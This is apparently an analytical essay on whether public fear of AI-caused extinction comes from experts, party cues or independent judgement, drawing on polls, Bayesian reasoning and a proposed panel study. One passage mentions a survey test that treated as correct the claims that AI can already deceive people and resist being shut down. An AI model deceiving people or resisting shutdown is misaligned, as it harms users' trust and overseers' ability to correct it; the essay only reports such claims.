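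A higher public number doesn't show that people ignored experts, or that they are alarmist unless the experts' lower number is right. Suppose a woman remembers three experts' estimates from the news, 5%, 10% and 90%, and averages them to get 35%. Her answer is seven times the researchers' 2023 median, even though she relied entirely on experts. High estimates make better headlines, so people may well hear them more often.

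A lower median among the public doesn't show that only an elite is concerned, because many people can be worried even when the median is low. In Public First's American poll, the median was near 1%, but about a quarter of people with an opinion gave 10% or more, far too many to be an elite.

### How much one match is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a match should change someone's mind:

odds of copying after a match = odds before × P(match if copied) / P(match if independent)

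If public and expert estimates have a 60% chance of matching closely when the public copies experts and a 40% chance when it doesn't, seeing a close match multiplies the odds that the public copies experts by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Someone who gave copying a 50% chance beforehand would raise it to 60%, and someone who started at 25% would move to 33%.

Two groups' median estimates are quite likely to match without copying, because people favour a few round numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that each group's median is equally likely to be 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% or 10%, and that neither group influences the other. If medians within a factor of two of each other count as a match, 13 of the 25 combinations match, or 52%. Even if copying guaranteed a match, observing one would less than double the odds that copying had occurred.

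A miss lowers the odds of elite influence. With the original figures, it multiplies them by 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The tournament's public sample gave an estimate close to that of the AI experts (2% versus 3%) but not to that of the nuclear experts (2% versus 0.5%). If we treat these as one match and one miss, and use the same probabilities for both, their effects on the odds cancel out.

Moving someone from even odds to 95% confidence in copying would take eight independent matches. Eight matches from one survey wouldn't be independent, because the same people may type the same favourite number each time.

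The response format can also explain a match between public and expert estimates. If a request for a percentage leads most people to answer between 1% and 10%, both groups will answer in that range whatever they have heard. The tournament's public sample gave a far lower median when asked for odds instead of a percentage. People who had learned the experts' 3% should have been able to write it as roughly 1 in 33, so few in the sample can have been repeating a remembered figure.

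### Do people who defer to science worry more?

If people take their fears about AI from scientists, those who respect science most should be the most afraid. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and grouped them by their orientation towards science, a measure that combined trust in science, willingness to give scientists a role in public decisions, and confidence that science benefits society. The middle two columns count people who chose one of the top two of five answers.

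| Orientation towards science | AI is risky for society | AI is beneficial for society | Support AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 52.9% | 18.0% | 50.2% |
| Moderate | 44.4% | 22.1% | 58.6% |
| High | 48.4% | 36.6% | 74.9% |

The people most favourable to science were slightly less likely than the least favourable to see AI as risky, and twice as likely to see it as beneficial. This counts against the idea that deference to scientists is the main source of concern about AI. But the question was about risk in general, and many scientists are optimistic about AI. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 56% of AI experts expected it to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. People who defer to science may have adopted experts' optimism as well as their concerns. The link with seeing AI as beneficial is also partly due to how favourability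 to science was measured, since the measure includes confidence that science does good.

The 39-point gap in Pew's survey shows that the public hasn't adopted all of the experts' views, but it may have adopted only their warnings.

Another test is whether the public's beliefs about different risks are related in the same way as experts' beliefs. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how experts and American registered voters judged 18 scenarios of harm from AI. In both groups, people who thought one risk likely tended to think certain others likely. But voters who thought misuse of AI likely also tended to think political harms, economic harms and catastrophe likely, while these judgments were less closely related among experts. Voters therefore seem to rely more on an overall feeling about AI, though they could still have learned a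 conclusion from experts without learning the reasoning behind it.

The Harvard audience provides weaker evidence. Before the event, people who had read a great deal about extinction from AI gave estimates similar to those of newcomers. If reading the arguments had raised people's estimates, the well-read should have given higher ones than newcomers. But newcomers who weren't already worried probably stayed at home, which could have hidden such an effect.

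### Equal shares of Trump and Harris voters

Politico's September 2026 poll can be used to test for party influence. The Blaze breaks down the results by 2024 vote, and Landymore also reports an even split on "almost certain".

| Answer | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
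| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause AI development | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue AI development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

If party leaders were the main source of the most extreme fear, that fear should be more common on one side. The equal shares of 17% suggest that they weren't, though sampling error could hide a small difference. If about 700 of the 2,064 respondents voted for each candidate, the margin of error on the difference is about four points. Careless respondents in both parties may also have given some of the "almost certain" answers.

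Party seems to matter elsewhere in the table. Harris voters were 9 points more likely to see a significant risk and 14 points more likely to want a pause. This would make sense if voters took cues about policy more than about danger. A Trump supporter can accept his argument that America should lead the AI race and still think AI is very dangerous.

Other polls weaken a simple party explanation. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that in early March 2026, 58% of Republicans and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. Around the same time, YouGov found Democrats more concerned than Republicans about technology ending the human race. A party message that AI is dangerous, or that it's safe, should have moved answers to both questions in the same direction. Perhaps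 "control" reminds conservatives of lost freedom. Still, liberals' concern about extinction has grown in YouGov's longer series, which suggests that politics has some influence.

None of this rules out influence from experts. Scientists who warn the whole country should raise fear in both parties, which would produce equal shares of worried people in each. A film like *Terminator* would have the same effect, so equal shares don't show which of the two raised the fear.

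### Can distrusted people persuade?

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while 24% had some or a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% both distrusted these leaders and worried about survival. People who trusted the leaders could make up at most a third of those who were worried.

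Distrust seems to limit how far company leaders can persuade people. Engagious found some support for this in its first focus groups, in late July. Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible.

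This is suggestive, but the groups were small, and the firm changed other parts of the script too. It was also looking for messages that would build support for regulation. Most participants first heard of the break-in from the script. Outside a focus group, they would have to hear about it from a journalist or a campaigner, so even an event that persuades people by itself may reach them through elites.

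The opposite reading is that a warning can persuade people *because* they distrust the speaker. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found in 1966 that a convicted criminal was much more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than when he argued for weaker ones. Someone who expects AI executives to praise their products may take notice when the executives call those products dangerous.

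This works only if people see the warning as contrary to the executives' interests. In Politico's poll, 26% called the warnings a marketing stunt. If opinion was the same in both September polls, at least 48% of adults distrusted AI leaders without calling the warnings a stunt, so such a warning might still persuade many people. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans said in October that AI was developing too fast, which matches the view of the executives who want to slow down. But people could easily think so without having heard of Amodei's essay.

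Distrust could also cause the fear, since a powerful technology is more frightening when people don't trust those who control it. In that case the executives would be raising concern without persuading anyone. Quinnipiac could help by publishing separate results on concern for people who trust the leaders and people who don't, although a difference might have several causes.

People can distrust executives and still trust experts. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults, found that university researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one in five people trusted nobody. Among those who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the lowest scorers. But the test treated the claims that AI can already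 deceive people and resist being shut down as correct, so worried people may have scored well partly because they were ready to believe such things.

### Does the public know what experts estimate?

People can copy only what they think experts believe. Someone who answers 40% because they wrongly think most researchers put the risk at 50% is following perceived expert opinion, even though their answer is far from the experts' actual estimates. Someone else may give an answer of 3%, matching the tournament's AI experts, without having got it from them, because they believe researchers dismiss the whole idea.

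A reader who half remembers the news coverage of surveys of AI researchers might think that experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, 10% or even 58%. In March 2023, a New York Times essay by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of the researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. After the next survey, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reduced thousands of conflicting answers to one number and left disempowerment out of its headline. A report on the same survey carried by OODA Loop said that almost 58% of researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction or other extremely bad outcomes.

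There is some evidence that experts at least drew attention to the subject. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) discusses work by Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman (2019), who argue that experts' statements shaped how the public perceives existential risk from AI. They studied Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018 and found that talk of such risks became popular in late 2014, after prominent people had spoken out. However, people who post about AI are unusually interested in it, and getting people to discuss a risk is different from determining how likely they think it is.

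The most closely related surveys of what people think experts believe are about AI's benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about beneficial uses of AI. The messages made people perceive more agreement, which made them more hopeful and more supportive of AI research. Similar messages about extinction might raise fear in the same way, but scientists disagree widely about that risk, and an honest message would have to include that disagreement. In experiments on climate change, consensus messages have usually corrected people's beliefs about what scientists think far more than they have raised people's own worry.

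*Learning from and about scientists* (2024), a study of climate opinion, proposes that a message about consensus may also change how people see the scientists. Someone who hears that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of disaster might worry more about AI, or might decide that the researchers are reckless or prone to exaggeration.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is right

The public's fear of AI could be well founded even if people copied it from experts. Most people believe smoking causes cancer because doctors told them, which is a good reason to believe it. A belief someone reaches alone can be badly mistaken, for instance if it rests on one film or one strange conversation with a chatbot. The danger could also be real even if companies had spread fear of extinction purely to win favourable rules.

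A belief copied from experts is only as reliable as the experts' own. Émile Torres, a philosopher at Case Western Reserve University quoted in the article on OODA Loop, says that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record". Torres points to a 2012 study in which experts' long-run predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. Experts did better on the tournament's short-run questions, but those results are little evidence of how well they can predict extinction. Following the experts is therefore sensible to the extent that their arguments and knowledge are good, which can't be judged from a survey of the public.

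The source of the public's belief affects how much its agreement with experts counts as evidence. If the two groups reached similar estimates from separate information, their agreement would be some reason for confidence in both, but it would add nothing if the public had simply repeated the experts. Writing about Politico's 63%, the political news site Talking Points Memo warned against assuming that majority opinion is a good guide to reality on this subject.

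### A study that could separate the explanations

The best test would be to interview the same people several times. Interviewers would ask them which warnings, incidents and films about AI they had come across, what probability of catastrophe they thought a typical AI researcher would give, and what their own estimate was. They would ask some people for percentages and others for odds, to see whether the format affected the answers.

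The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the interviews are practical. The centre questioned 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and 1,241 of them again in June and July. Opposition to new data centres in their area rose by about 12 points, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, so a panel of this size can detect a substantial shift on one subject. The centre asked how much people had heard about AI, but not about extinction or expert opinion, and it could add those two questions at little cost.

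Noisy answers would make links harder to see. Between the two interviews, people's answers about how much they had heard had a correlation of 0.56, and their answers about AI's effect on the country had one of 0.64. If all of that instability were noise, a true correlation of 0.5 between exposure and opinion would show up as only

0.5 × √(0.56 × 0.64) ≈ 0.3

Some of the instability must reflect real changes, so the problem is probably less severe than this. It is still a reason to use a large panel and more than two interviews.

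The order of changes also matters, because people may assume that experts agree with them, in which case a rise in their own fear would also raise their guess about expert opinion. Interviewing the panel three or more times would help show which tends to change first, but an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could tell a random third of the panel that the median AI researcher in a large survey said 10%, another third that the median member of the public in an earlier survey said 10%, and the rest nothing. The second message would require a real public survey with that result. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

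| Explanation | Changes between interviews | Effect of the 10% figure |
|---|---|---|
| People copy experts | Their idea of expert opinion changes first, then their own estimate | Larger when it comes from researchers |
| Films and news influence everyone | Both change together after people see the same material | Similar from either source |
| People judge independently | Their own estimate changes without regard to expert opinion | Small from either source |

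The second group is necessary because any number can pull answers towards it, as the death counts did in the study by Lichtenstein and colleagues. If people copy researchers, those who had thought that researchers would say 40% should lower their own estimates after learning the real figure, and those who had guessed 1% should raise theirs. Interviewing them again a month later would show whether the changes lasted.

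Such a study could measure how much experts influence the public from now on, but it couldn't show where people's existing fears came from, because nobody recorded what those people thought experts believed before the fears began.
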